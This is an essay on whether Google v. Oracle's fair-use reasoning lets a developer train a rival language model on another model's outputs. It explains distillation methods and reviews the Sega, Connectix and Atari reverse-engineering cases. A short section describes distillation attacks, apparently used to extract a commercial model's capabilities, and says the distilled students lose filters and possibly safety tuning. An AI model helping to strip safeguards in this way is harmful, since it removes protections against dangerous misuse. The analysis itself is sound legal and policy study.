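# Google v. Oracle and AI distillation: whether the right to copy a software interface extends to training a rival model on another model's outputs

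## What distillation is and what copyright protects

Distillation is the training of one artificial intelligence (AI) model on the outputs of another, so that the first learns to behave like the second. Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model being trained the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

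*Google v. Oracle* (2021) concerned an older way of building on a competitor's product. Google had copied part of the application programming interface (API) of Oracle's Java into its Android phone software without permission. An API is the fixed set of commands that one program uses to call another. The US Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying of protected works.

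Does the reasoning that let Google copy a software interface also let an AI developer train a rival model on another model's outputs, without accessing its weights? If so, what happens to the protections the original model's maker put in place, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests?

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of how AI developers use other people's works, gives an example from Dickens. Many people would guess that "foolishness" comes after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", and a good model gives that word a high probability. The software around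 the model then picks a token, often at random from among the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. It runs the function again for each new token. Lawyers and engineers call the finished text, whether prose, computer code or written-out reasoning, the model's outputs.

The model's weights, which are billions of learned numbers, determine what the function computes. They start out random. During pre-training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, checks how much probability it assigned to each token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Later rounds of training, such as post-training and fine-tuning, repeat this kind of adjustment with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material.

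The value sits mostly in the weights. As the U.S. Copyright Office points out, Meta lets anyone read the code that defines the structure of its Llama models but asks for a licence agreement before it hands over the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep control of the models behind their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, by running them on cloud servers. Customers send queries and get text back, through a chat product or through an API. (The word has the same sense here as in the Java case, though this interface carries questions and answers.)

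### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They thought the field had been held back because people equated a network's knowledge with its weights, and so could not see how to move that knowledge into a network with a different structure. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A second network can learn this mapping without copying any of the first network's weights, which is where much of the legal difficulty begins.

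Their method relies on the probabilities that a teacher gives to wrong answers. An image classifier looking at a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two carries information about how the classifier generalises. To make such small numbers count in training, Hinton and colleagues flattened the probabilities with a temperature, $T$:

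$$p_i = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's raw score (its logit) for option $i$, the sum in the denominator runs over all the options $j$, and $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for option $i$. Models normally run at $T=1$. A higher $T$ moves probability from the favourite to the rest. The student's own scores, $z_i$, go through the same formula at the same temperature and give its probabilities, $q_i$. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the cross-entropy,

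$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i,$$

which is lowest when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. Where the correct answers were known, the three researchers added a second term for getting them right, and multiplied the soft term by $T^2$ because its influence otherwise shrinks as the temperature rises.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, with ordinary training, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. After they corrected one setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned from the large network's probabilities for other digits.

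### Training on text alone

A competitor who queries a commercial model usually gets text without the probabilities behind it. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call distilling from text alone black-box distillation. In white-box distillation, the distiller can read the teacher's probabilities or internal states. A black-box distiller cannot use the formula above because it requires $p_i$.

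The way around this problem comes from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a teacher model translate a set of sentences, then trained the student on the translations as if they were ordinary data. They used the teacher's most probable translation, or a close approximation to it, and noted that one could also sample translations at random. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) makes the same distinction between token-level distillation, which matches the probabilities for each next token, and sequence-level distillation, which transfers the whole generated answer.

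For a modern chatbot, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_n|}\log q_\theta\big(y_{n,t}\mid x_n,\, y_{n,<t}\big).$$

$N$ is the number of queries, $x_n$ is one query, and $y_n$ is the teacher's answer to it, which is $|y_n|$ tokens long. Token $t$ of that answer is $y_{n,t}$, and the tokens before it are $y_{n,<t}$. The student's weights are $\theta$, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The student learns to predict the next token, as any language model does, but from the teacher's answers instead of web pages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, describe this method as the de facto standard for distilling models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

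A toy case shows the difference between the two objectives. Suppose that only three tokens exist, and that after "it was the age of" the teacher's scores are 4 for "foolishness", 2 for "folly" and 0 for "carrots". The untrained student gives each token a probability of one third. The last two rows of the table show in which direction and how strongly one training example pushes each of the student's scores.

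| | foolishness | folly | carrots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability at $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Teacher's probability at $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's probability before training | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Push from the probabilities at $T=2$ | +0.166 | −0.044 | −0.122 |
| Push from the sampled word "foolishness" | +0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 |

When the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, its loss starts at 1.099 and can fall to 0.832, and a single example is enough to rank "folly" above "carrots". Training on one sampled word pushes both down equally. An outsider can make up for the missing probabilities with more queries. If the distiller asks a thousand times at $T=1$, the teacher will output "folly" about 117 times and "carrots" about 16 times, and a student trained on all thousand answers ends up near the teacher's probabilities.

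### What a distiller does, in order

The distiller begins by choosing queries. Chi and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, took 200,000 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A distiller who wants one particular skill chooses more narrowly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It describes variations on a single prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same capability.

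The distiller next collects the teacher's answers. The Microsoft team sent its queries to GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, and saved the responses. A distiller can also ask the teacher to write out its reasoning, which produces step-by-step training text. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* cautions that such rationales are not ground truth about the hidden steps. The lawyer Tishler (2026) explains in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that API access is enough to do this, without a break-in. Customers will normally have accepted terms of use that restrict how they may use that access.

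The distiller then trains the student on the teacher's answers. The Microsoft team trained five open models, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families, going through the answers three times in about 2,400 rounds of adjustment. On 500 fresh queries, scored by another OpenAI model, the smallest Llama rose from 44.0 to 47.6. The largest Qwen rose only from 50.0 to 50.6, compared with the teacher's 51.7, and it got slightly worse on one set of questions from a different source. Plain training on text works, but the gains are smaller than the word "distillation" may suggest, at least for students that were already competent.

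Some better methods still need only text. Chi and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when the network classified its answers as the teacher's. The largest Qwen then scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher. Chen and colleagues got similar or better results about ten times faster by pairing each of the teacher's answers with the student's own weaker attempt and training the student to prefer the teacher's. In the Microsoft results, students with plain training shared more short runs of words with the teacher than the better students did, yet scored lower. This matters for copyright because it shows that a student can be closer to its teacher in wording without being closer in quality.

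### Safety tuning and the safeguards around a model

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, including harmful text. Developers therefore add safety tuning, a further round of training that changes the model's weights so that it refuses dangerous requests or handles them carefully. A refusal is also an output, so a distiller who sends a dangerous query can save the refusal with the model's other outputs.

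Other safeguards operate outside the model's weights. The U.S. Copyright Office lists filters that intercept a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user, and hidden instructions that the operator adds to the start of every conversation. Anthropic also verifies certain kinds of account and runs classifiers to detect suspicious patterns of use. Users do find ways past these safeguards.

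The student model does not inherit the original model's outer layer of filters and checks, because it runs on the distiller's machines with only those the distiller installs. It is harder to say whether the student keeps the original's tuned behaviour, because some of that behaviour is present in the text the distiller collects. Anthropic says that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", but its announcement reports no experiment that tested this.

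### Expression, methods and fair use

American copyright protects original works of authorship, including computer programs, which count as literary works. The bar for originality is low, and the work need not be novel or good. But under subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 102*, protection never extends to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gave it. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western states, says more simply that only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted.

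Congress had software in mind when it wrote this provision. The House committee report on section 102 notes a concern that copyright in programs might extend to the programmer's methods. It says that copyright protects the expression the programmer adopted, but not the processes and methods in the program. For example, copyright lets the author of a program that sorts a list of names stop others from copying the code, but not stop a competitor from working out the sorting method and writing new code for it.

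Distillation is hard to place wholly on the free side of that line, because the process copies the teacher's text. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, writes that distillation "copies behaviour, not text", which fairly describes the aim, and often the finished student, but is less accurate about the process. The distiller saves the teacher's answers word for word and feeds them through training in batches. For training data in general, the U.S. Copyright Office considers that building and using such a collection involves the right of reproduction if the works in it have copyright, even if the developer deletes the files afterwards. Whether a machine's answers have copyright is itself in dispute. Some of the wording may also survive in the student. The Office cites research by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who argue that the patterns a model learns can be highly abstract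 or so specific that they amount to the training text itself.

To win, a copyright owner has to prove ownership of a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. The Supreme Court set out that test in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). Fair use matters only once there is protected expression and someone has copied it; a person who has taken a bare method needs no excuse. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, section 107 of the same title, tells courts to consider four factors:

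1. The purpose and character of the use: what the copier did with the work and why, and whether the use was commercial or for nonprofit education. Courts also ask here whether the use was transformative, meaning that it had a further purpose or a different character from the original.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work: what kind of work it is, for instance a novel or a piece of functional software.
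3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used: how much the copier took, and how important it was, in relation to the whole work.
4. The effect on the market: whether the use harms the sales or the value of the original.

The statute does not assign weights to these factors or set a total score that a defendant must reach. The House report on section 107 calls fair use an "equitable rule of reason" and says that no general definition is possible and that each case must be decided on its own facts. Under that approach, a court weighs even a plainly commercial purpose along with the other factors.

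## Google v. Oracle: why copying the Java interface was fair use

On April 5, 2021, the Supreme Court applied the four fair use factors to a software interface in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.*, 593 U.S. 1, and ruled for Google by six votes to two. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the majority opinion. Justice Samuel Alito joined Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the Court after the oral argument, took no part.

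### What Google copied and what it wrote

Sun Microsystems developed Java in the 1990s so that programmers could write a program once and run it on many kinds of computer. Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Anyone may use the Java language for free. The wider Java platform includes a library of prewritten programs for common tasks, called methods, which Sun grouped into classes and then into packages. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that ruled against Google in 2018, counted 166 packages, 3,000 classes and more than 30,000 methods in the library as of 2008. Its opinion is the first document in Google's *Appendix* (2019), which contains the lower-court rulings the company filed with the Supreme Court.

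The Supreme Court used a method called `max` as its example. A programmer who wants the larger of 4 and 6 writes a method call, `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)`, and gets back 6. The code behind that call is short:

```java
package java.lang;                         // declaring code: the package
public class Math {                        // declaring code: the class
    public static int max(int x, int y) {  // declaring code: the method
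        if (x > y) return x;               // implementing code
        else return y;                     // implementing code
    }
}
```

The declaring code gives the method its name and its place in the library. It also specifies the method's input, here two whole numbers, and its output, one whole number. The implementing code compares the two numbers. When a program runs, the computer uses the names in the call to find the matching declaration, then carries out the implementing code beneath it.

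An engineer could replace the two implementing lines with `return x > y ? x : y;` and every existing call would still work. But if the engineer renamed the method from `max` to `larger`, every program that calls `max` would fail, and every programmer who knew the old name would have to learn the new one.

Google bought the start-up Android in 2005 and set out to build software for phones. It discussed a licence with Sun, but the talks failed, partly because Google wanted to let phone makers modify the code, which threatened Sun's promise that Java programs would run anywhere. Google's engineers tried and failed to write their own API. According to the Federal Circuit, Google then chose to use Java anyway and defend the decision, "perhaps making enemies along the way".

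Google copied the declaring code for 37 packages word for word, about 11,500 lines, along with the arrangement of methods into classes and packages. This was about 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the whole Java API, including its implementing code, though the 37 packages were 22% of the API's packages. Google wrote its own implementing code for all 37. It also wrote many new declarations for tasks that only a smartphone performs, as Lemley and Samuelson (2021) point out in *Interfaces and Interoperability After Google v. Oracle*.

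### Two juries and three appeals

Oracle sued Google in 2010 for infringing its patents and copyrights. The first jury rejected the patent claims and found copyright infringement, but could not agree on fair use. Judge William Alsup then ruled that copyright did not protect the copied material. The appeal went to the Federal Circuit because the lawsuit had included patent claims. That court reversed Alsup's ruling in 2014 and ordered a second trial on fair use.

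In 2016 a jury of ten found unanimously for Google. Oracle's claim had grown to nine billion dollars by then. The Federal Circuit overturned the verdict in 2018, finding that the purpose of the copying and the harm to Oracle's market weighed heavily against Google. It found that the nature of the work favoured Google and that the amount copied was neutral at best.

Before turning to the fair use factors, the Supreme Court held that judges must accept the jury's findings of fact, such as whether Android took sales from Java, but decide for themselves whether those facts amount to fair use. The jury had given no reasons, so the Court assumed that the jury had believed Google's evidence wherever the evidence conflicted. Several of the findings below therefore concern what this jury could reasonably have believed about Sun and Google, and are not rules about every interface.

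### The nature of declaring code

Breyer began with the nature of the work, which the statute lists second. Copyright protects some works, such as novels, more strongly than others, such as factual reports. Breyer placed declaring code further from the core of copyright than most computer programs.

The Court found fair use partly because of the role of declaring code, which links method calls to implementing code. Oracle claimed no copyright in the method calls, and Google had not copied the implementing code, which was copyrighted. The declarations also reflected a scheme for dividing computing into tasks and grouping them under headings, which nobody claimed to own. Breyer compared this scheme to cabinets, drawers and files, and to the Dewey decimal system. Because the declarations were "inextricably bound" to all of this, protecting them risked restricting ideas that copyright leaves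 free.

The jury had also heard that writing the two kinds of code takes different talents. People who write implementing code worry about how quickly a task runs and how much memory or battery power it uses. The people at Sun who named the commands wanted names that programmers could easily remember, because Sun hoped programmers would learn its system and then be reluctant to leave it.

That strategy worked, and some six million programmers learned Java. Breyer reasoned that much of the declarations' value therefore came from people who held no copyright in them but had spent their own time learning them. He returned to this point under each of the other factors.

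The Federal Circuit had agreed that the nature of the work favoured Google, but gave this factor little weight. Its judges warned that if the functional nature of code could decide a case, that would negate Congress's decision to protect software by copyright. Breyer thought this was unlikely because declaring code is so different from other code. Excusing the copying of declarations does not change the protection of implementing code.

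### The purpose of the copying

Google's argument about the purpose of its use was weakened because it had copied the declarations exactly and used them for the same job they did in Java, letting programmers call prewritten methods. The Federal Circuit thought this settled the question of purpose. It held that moving code from desktop computers to phones was only a change of format, and noted that Java was already running on phones from Nokia, Danger and SavaJe.

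Breyer replied that almost any unauthorised use of a program, even for teaching or research, keeps the code's original function. If that ruled out fair use, the defence would hardly exist for software. He looked instead at what Google had made with the copied lines. Android was a new smartphone platform that gave programmers a tool for creating further programs, which Breyer tied to copyright's constitutional purpose of promoting progress. Google had also limited itself to tasks useful on a phone and had written new code to perform them.

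Some outside groups that filed briefs called this reimplementation, which means building a new system that responds to the words and syntax of an old one. The jury had heard that reimplementation was common in the software industry, that programmers depended on it to keep using their skills, and that Sun had reused older interfaces when it created Java. There was also evidence that Sun's executives had expected to benefit if Java spread to smartphones.

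Android was a commercial product that, according to the Federal Circuit, had brought in more than $42 billion from advertising. Breyer did not find this decisive, because many fair uses, such as news reporting, also make money.

The parties disputed Google's motives. Oracle's evidence suggested that Google knew it needed a licence and copied the API to get Android to market faster. Google's witnesses said the company believed, based on industry custom, that anyone was free to reuse declarations. Under the Federal Circuit's approach, bad faith could count against a copier, but good faith could not count in its favour. Breyer doubted that bad faith has any place in the analysis, and quoted the fair use scholar Judge Pierre Leval: "Copyright is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved." But he did not rule it out, saying only that it could not change the result here, given the other factors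 and a jury that had heard the disputed evidence and found for Google.

### How much Google took

Google copied 11,500 lines of code, which was virtually all the declaring code needed to call up hundreds of tasks but a tiny part of the API as a whole. Breyer thought it made more sense to compare the copied lines with the whole API, including the millions of lines Google had not copied, because declarations exist to call up implementing code.

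It was harder to decide whether Google had copied more than it needed. The parties agreed at trial that writing in Java requires only 170 lines of the declaring code, so the Federal Circuit found that Google had copied 11,330 lines too many. The court noted that Google had admitted it could have written its own declarations, and that copying is not "necessary" simply because it is easier.

Breyer thought this calculation rested on a mistaken view of Google's aim. Besides making the Java language work on its phones, Google wanted programmers to apply what they knew of the Java API when they wrote new programs for Android. Breyer called the declaring code "the key that it needed to unlock the programmers' creative energies". Google could have written different declarations, but the jury could have found that doing so would not have achieved that aim.

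The two courts disagreed about whether Google could copy the interface to attract programmers who already knew it. The Federal Circuit thought Google wanted trained programmers without paying to train them, and it held that nobody has a right to copy a work in order to profit from its popularity. The Supreme Court thought letting those programmers use their training elsewhere was a legitimate purpose, and it used that purpose to decide how much Google could copy. A court that accepted the purpose but defined it more narrowly could have ruled against Google on the same 11,500 lines.

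### Market harm and public benefit

On the last factor, Oracle argued that Android had destroyed its business of licensing Java for mobile devices. Breyer found enough evidence in the record for the jury to think otherwise. Java's main market was desktop and laptop computers, and Sun had repeatedly tried and failed to move into phones. In 2006, before Android appeared, Sun's executives forecast lower revenue from mobile phones. Sun's former chief executive testified that Android was not the reason the company had failed to build a smartphone. Witnesses also distinguished the simpler devices that used Java, such as Amazon's Kindle reader, from more advanced ones that ran Android, such as the Kindle Fire tablet.

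The Federal Circuit had relied on the failed licence talks as proof that Oracle had a market to lose. Breyer pointed out that the talks covered far more than 37 packages of declaring code, including implementing code and the use of the Java brand. He also cited a leading treatise's warning about circular reasoning. Every copyright owner who sues could have charged the defendant for a licence, so if that lost fee always counted as market harm, every owner would win on this factor.

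Breyer accepted that Oracle might have collected a lot of money if it had won. But he reasoned that people may choose a new interface because it is well designed and later stay because they are used to it. He attributed much of Android's profit to what programmers had invested in learning Java, and saw no sign that Congress wanted copyright to protect that investment for Oracle.

The Court also weighed the copying's effect on the public. Breyer said that courts should ask whether copying will produce benefits that copyright is meant to promote, such as new creative work, and how those benefits compare with the owner's likely losses. He thought that letting Oracle enforce its copyright would turn the declarations into a lock on future programs, and "Oracle alone would hold the key". The public benefit he had in mind was more programs, written by people who could use commands they already knew.

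### Compatible programs and transferable skills

Google did not design Android to run existing Java programs, although some people think it copied the interface for that purpose because the case is often described as a victory for interoperability. The Federal Circuit referred to "unrebutted evidence" that Google had deliberately made Android incompatible with the Java platform, and noted that by 2018 the company had dropped its interoperability arguments.

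Some programs ran unchanged on both Android and the Java platform, but many needed adapting. Lemley and Samuelson note that Google left out 129 Java packages, many of which served functions that phones did not need, such as controlling a mouse. In 2012, Judge Alsup thought Google had copied what it needed for "a degree of interoperability". The Supreme Court's decision does not depend on how compatible the two systems were.

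| | What carries over | Did Android do this? | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility of programs | A finished program works on, or with, another system | Only partly | Not the ground of the holding |
| Reuse of skills | People apply commands they have learned to new programs | Yes | The purpose that justified the copying |
| Reimplementation of an interface | New implementing code answers to old declarations | Yes | The method by which Google served that purpose |

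Breyer's statement of the holding makes it fairly clear that the copying was fair because it let programmers apply skills they already had to programs that did not exist yet. Google had reimplemented an interface and taken only what it needed to let users, meaning programmers, "put their accrued talents to work in a new and transformative program". His answer to the argument about 170 lines also makes sense only on this ground, because he measured necessity by what programmers knew, not by what old programs required.

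Two hypothetical cases separate compatibility from the reuse of programmers' skills. Suppose Google had renamed every command but supplied a translator that converted old Java programs automatically. Those programs would have run on Android, but programmers would have had to learn the new names before writing anything new, so the Court's main reason for excusing the copying would have been missing. Now suppose that no old program ran on Android, but every familiar command still worked in new programs. Breyer's reasoning would have applied without much change.

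Lemley and Samuelson say the Court recognised an interoperability "of humans with software". They suggest that the justices said little about compatibility because this was not a true compatibility case, unlike earlier disputes in which a rival's product needed another company's interface to work with its programs. The Court did cite the reverse-engineering cases *Sega* and *Connectix* with approval, and it mentioned evidence that programs need shared interfaces to communicate. But it did not have to decide whether that need alone would have justified Google's copying.

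### What the Court left undecided

The Court never decided whether declaring code can be copyrighted. It assumed so "purely for argument's sake" and ruled that Google's copying was fair use. Google and most of its supporters had wanted a broader ruling that declaring code cannot be copyrighted. They relied on the rule in section 102(b), which the Congressional Research Service traces to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1880 case in which the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book describing an accounting system did not cover the system itself. If an API is likewise a system that programmers operate, anyone can copy its commands without relying on fair use.

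Lemley and Samuelson, who believe that interfaces should have no copyright, find support in Breyer's opinion, which compares the API mostly to things that copyright does not protect, such as library catalogues and the QWERTY keyboard. But the Court did not hold that interfaces are uncopyrightable. Lemley and Samuelson acknowledge that the Federal Circuit could keep treating them as copyrightable, and that a plaintiff who wants that court to hear the appeal can add a patent claim to the lawsuit.

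Breyer also limited how far the decision applies to other kinds of work. He wrote that computer programs are mainly functional, which makes it difficult to apply ordinary copyright concepts to them. He said the Court was not changing its earlier fair use decisions, including those on parodies, journalism and "knockoff" products. So the decision gives little direct help to someone who copies prose. The Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision also took a stricter view of when a new purpose favors fair use.

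Direct competitors also have reason for caution. Lemley and Samuelson expect owners of interfaces to argue that *Google* does not cover a rival in the same market, because the Court emphasized the difference between smartphones and desktop computers. The Court also had no contract to consider, since Oracle sued for patent and copyright infringement and Google had never accepted a Java licence that forbade what it did.

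### Justice Thomas's dissent

Thomas thought the majority had avoided deciding whether declaring code is copyrightable because it could not have answered honestly and still ruled for Google. Congress defined a computer program as instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result. Declaring code does this indirectly, by triggering the implementing code, so in Thomas's view Congress had protected both kinds and courts could not give one less protection than the other. He also said that implementing code, like declaring code, is tied to unprotected ideas.

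Thomas's reading of the definition is strong evidence that declaring code can be copyrighted. It is a weaker argument about fair use, because section 107 requires courts to consider the nature of the copyrighted work, and the law can excuse more copying of some works than of others. The majority could therefore accept nearly everything he said about the definition and still give declaring code less protection.

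His objection to the argument about reusing skills is harder to answer. Actors and singers invest time in learning the script of a Broadway musical, he wrote, but a large theatre may not copy a small theatre's script just to lure its actors and spare them from learning a new one. The majority did not reply to this example directly. The best answer from its reasoning is that actors who move would perform the same musical again, while programmers who moved to Android wrote new programs. That distinguishes the cases, but it also shows that the majority's reasoning depended on the new programs as well as the learned skill.

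Thomas also objected to the majority's use of "transformative". He argued that if the term covers any copying that helps someone create a new product, copyright owners lose their right to control adaptations. A film made from a novel is a new product, but the studio still needs permission. Breyer's answer was that he had confined his reasoning to an unusual kind of functional code. Without that limit, Thomas's objection would be very hard to answer.

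The two opinions differed most sharply over money. Thomas pointed to evidence that Amazon had used Android's free availability to negotiate a 97.5% discount on its Java licence, and that Samsung's contract with Oracle had shrunk from $40 million to about $1 million. Google responded that Amazon had licensed a different edition of Java, but Thomas thought this didn't matter because that edition was a smaller version of the same platform. He also thought Sun's failure to build a smartphone was irrelevant, because Oracle could have sold Google a licence, just as a novelist who cannot make films can still sell the film rights.

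The majority's distinction between simple and advanced devices does not fully explain this evidence. According to the Federal Circuit's account in Google's appendix, Amazon won its discount on a later Kindle reader, a simple device of the kind Breyer had placed on Java's side of the market. Android had put pressure on Oracle's prices even on that side. The jury may still have had grounds to blame Sun for most of its own decline, and an appeals court had to respect that finding.

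On this factor, the majority argued that Oracle had lost little, and also held that copyright did not reserve for Oracle the money earned from programmers' familiarity with Java. The second argument is persuasive to the extent that the value came from the programmers' own learning. Thomas's objection is much stronger where the value of a copied work comes mostly from what its owner spent to create it.

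## Sega, Connectix and Atari: copying a program to learn how it works

*Google v. Oracle* left open whether compatibility alone can justify copying a rival's program. Two federal appeals courts had faced that question between 1992 and 2000 in disputes over video game consoles. In each case, a company copied a console maker's program to learn how it worked, then sold a product of its own. Lawyers call this intermediate copying because the copies are made during development but do not appear in the finished product. A distiller likewise copies text that its finished model need not contain, so these cases are a natural place to start arguing that distillation is fair use.

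The companies had to copy because customers usually get software only as object code, the ones and zeros that a chip runs. A compiler produces object code from source code, which programmers write and people can read. To understand object code, an engineer uses a disassembler, which turns it back into something close to the original source. This makes at least one new copy of the program, whereas someone can learn an accounting system from a textbook without copying the book.

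### What Accolade needed from Sega's games

Accolade, an independent game company, wanted to sell its games for Sega's Genesis console. It considered a licence but gave up because Sega insisted on being the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (Reinhardt, 1992), Accolade's engineers instead bought a Genesis and three Sega cartridges, wired a decompiler into the console and printed out the games' code. They looked for what the three games had in common, then altered the code, loaded it back into a computer and studied the results. They then wrote a manual of the console's requirements, which they said contained none of Sega's code.

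In 1991 Sega showed a new version of the console that searched each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A and ran the game only if it found them in the right place. Accolade's engineers had already noticed the code containing these letters in every Sega game, though it seemed to do nothing. They now added it to their own games, where it took up 20 to 25 bytes out of 500,000 to 1,500,000.

Sega sued, and the trial judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. The Ninth Circuit lifted it. Reinhardt nevertheless rejected Accolade's argument that intermediate copying cannot infringe if the finished product does not. The Copyright Act gives owners the exclusive right to make copies, with no exception for intermediate ones, and Accolade's printouts and computer files were copies. He also refused to hold that disassembling a program to reach its ideas is always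 lawful. Accolade therefore had to rely on fair use. On the same reasoning, a distiller could not escape liability just by showing that its finished model contains none of the teacher model's text.

Reinhardt distinguished Accolade's ultimate aim in copying, selling games, from its direct aim, studying what the Genesis required. Accolade had not copied to avoid creative work, since it had originally developed most of the games for other machines. He did not think the market factor helped Sega either, because people who buy one video game often buy another, and the public gained more independently designed games. Accolade had copied entire programs, but this counted only slightly against it because its final use of them was so limited. Sega also complained that Accolade was free-riding on its investment, but Reinhardt answered that the Supreme Court had held in *Feist* that effort is not a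 basis for copyright.

He held that disassembly is fair use when it is "the only way to gain access" to a program's ideas and functional elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting that access. He accepted making games compatible with the Genesis as a legitimate reason but did not define the term generally.

Reinhardt rejected the trial judge's view that there were other ways to get the information. Peeling the chips and examining them produces only a physical diagram of the object code, which someone still has to translate. In a clean room, programmers work from a functional specification and never see the rival's code, but somebody must first discover the specification, and for the Genesis that required disassembly. Reinhardt added that many programs, such as word processors and spreadsheets, show how they work on the screen, so a competitor would probably have no need to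 disassemble them. The ruling is therefore much less useful to a company that could learn what it needs by using the product.

### A direct rival that played the same games

Accolade's customers still had to own a Genesis, but Connectix's Virtual Game Station let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp*, Canby (2000) had to decide whether the reasoning in *Sega* also protected a product that could replace the console.

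The program at issue was the PlayStation's BIOS, the built-in software that operates the console. Connectix's engineers bought a PlayStation, extracted the BIOS from a chip and ran it on their computers with their own simulation of Sony's hardware, using a debugging program to watch the signals passing between the two. When that was not enough, they disassembled parts of the BIOS. They had also tried attaching an instrument to the chip's input and output leads. This did not seem to require a copy, but it was of limited value because it showed only the signals between chips, not what happened inside them. Connectix's finished product contained none of Sony's code.

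The trial judge had ruled against Connectix because it used Sony's code to develop a product rather than just studying it. Canby called that distinction artificial, since Accolade had also experimented with Sega's code and reverse engineering often takes repeated trials. Sony also objected to the number of copies, because Connectix's computers made a new one every time an engineer started them with the BIOS. Sony argued that Connectix could have disassembled the whole program first and written its own BIOS from the result. Canby assumed this was true and still ruled for Connectix. He pointed out that the engineers would have made far fewer copies by leaving their computers on, and he saw no reason for copyright to depend on that.

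Canby accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but did not think this defeated fair use. Sony's copyright in its BIOS code did not give it control of every device that could play PlayStation games. A company that wants a monopoly over how something functions has to meet the stricter requirements of patent law, and Sony had asserted no patent. Connectix had written new code that let people play the games on a computer, so Canby called its product "modestly transformative" and treated Connectix as a legitimate competitor.

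Kwun and Dinh (2025) cite the case in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, written for technology trade groups, to support a right to compete even with the copyright owner's own product. That is a fair reading of what Canby said about lost sales. But Connectix's customers still needed PlayStation games, which Sony made or licensed. Canby did not consider a product that replaced both the console and the games.

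The finding that the product was transformative may also be less secure since the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision. Hwang (2025), in *Brief for Amicus Curae Foundation for American Innovation in Support of Defendant-Appellant*, explains that a commercial use with the same purpose as the original will now generally lose on the first fair use factor unless the copier has another justification, and argues that the need to reach a program's unprotected functions is one. This argument is probably the best defence of *Connectix* today, since playing the same games on a different screen is not much of a new purpose, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether the copying was necessary.

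### How Atari got its copy

Nintendo's console contained a lock chip, and authorised cartridges contained a matching key chip. Both ran a program called 10NES. In 1986 Atari tried to break the code by monitoring the signals between the two chips. It then peeled the chips with chemicals and examined them under a microscope, but could not decipher enough of the code to build a key. In December 1987 Atari took a licence from Nintendo, which limited it to five new games a year and kept those games off other home video systems for two years.

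Early in 1988 Atari's lawyer asked the Copyright Office for a copy of the 10NES source code. The Office may supply such copies for use in litigation, and the lawyer stated that Atari was the defendant in an infringement case. No such case existed until Nintendo sued for infringement in November 1989. Atari used the source code to correct errors in its transcription of the chips. It then wrote its own program, Rabbit, which produced the signals that unlocked the console.

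The Federal Circuit, which later ruled against Google, upheld an injunction against Atari a month before the Ninth Circuit decided *Sega*. In *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc*, Rader (1992) agreed that reverse engineering a program to discover its unprotected ideas is fair use, and that Atari had been free to peel chips it rightfully possessed and transcribe their code. But he held that nobody can claim fair use without "an authorized copy" of the work. He relied on *Harper & Row* (1985), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed extracts from a stolen manuscript of President Ford's memoirs. Atari therefore had no fair use defence for any copying derived from the source code it had obtained from the Copyright Office.

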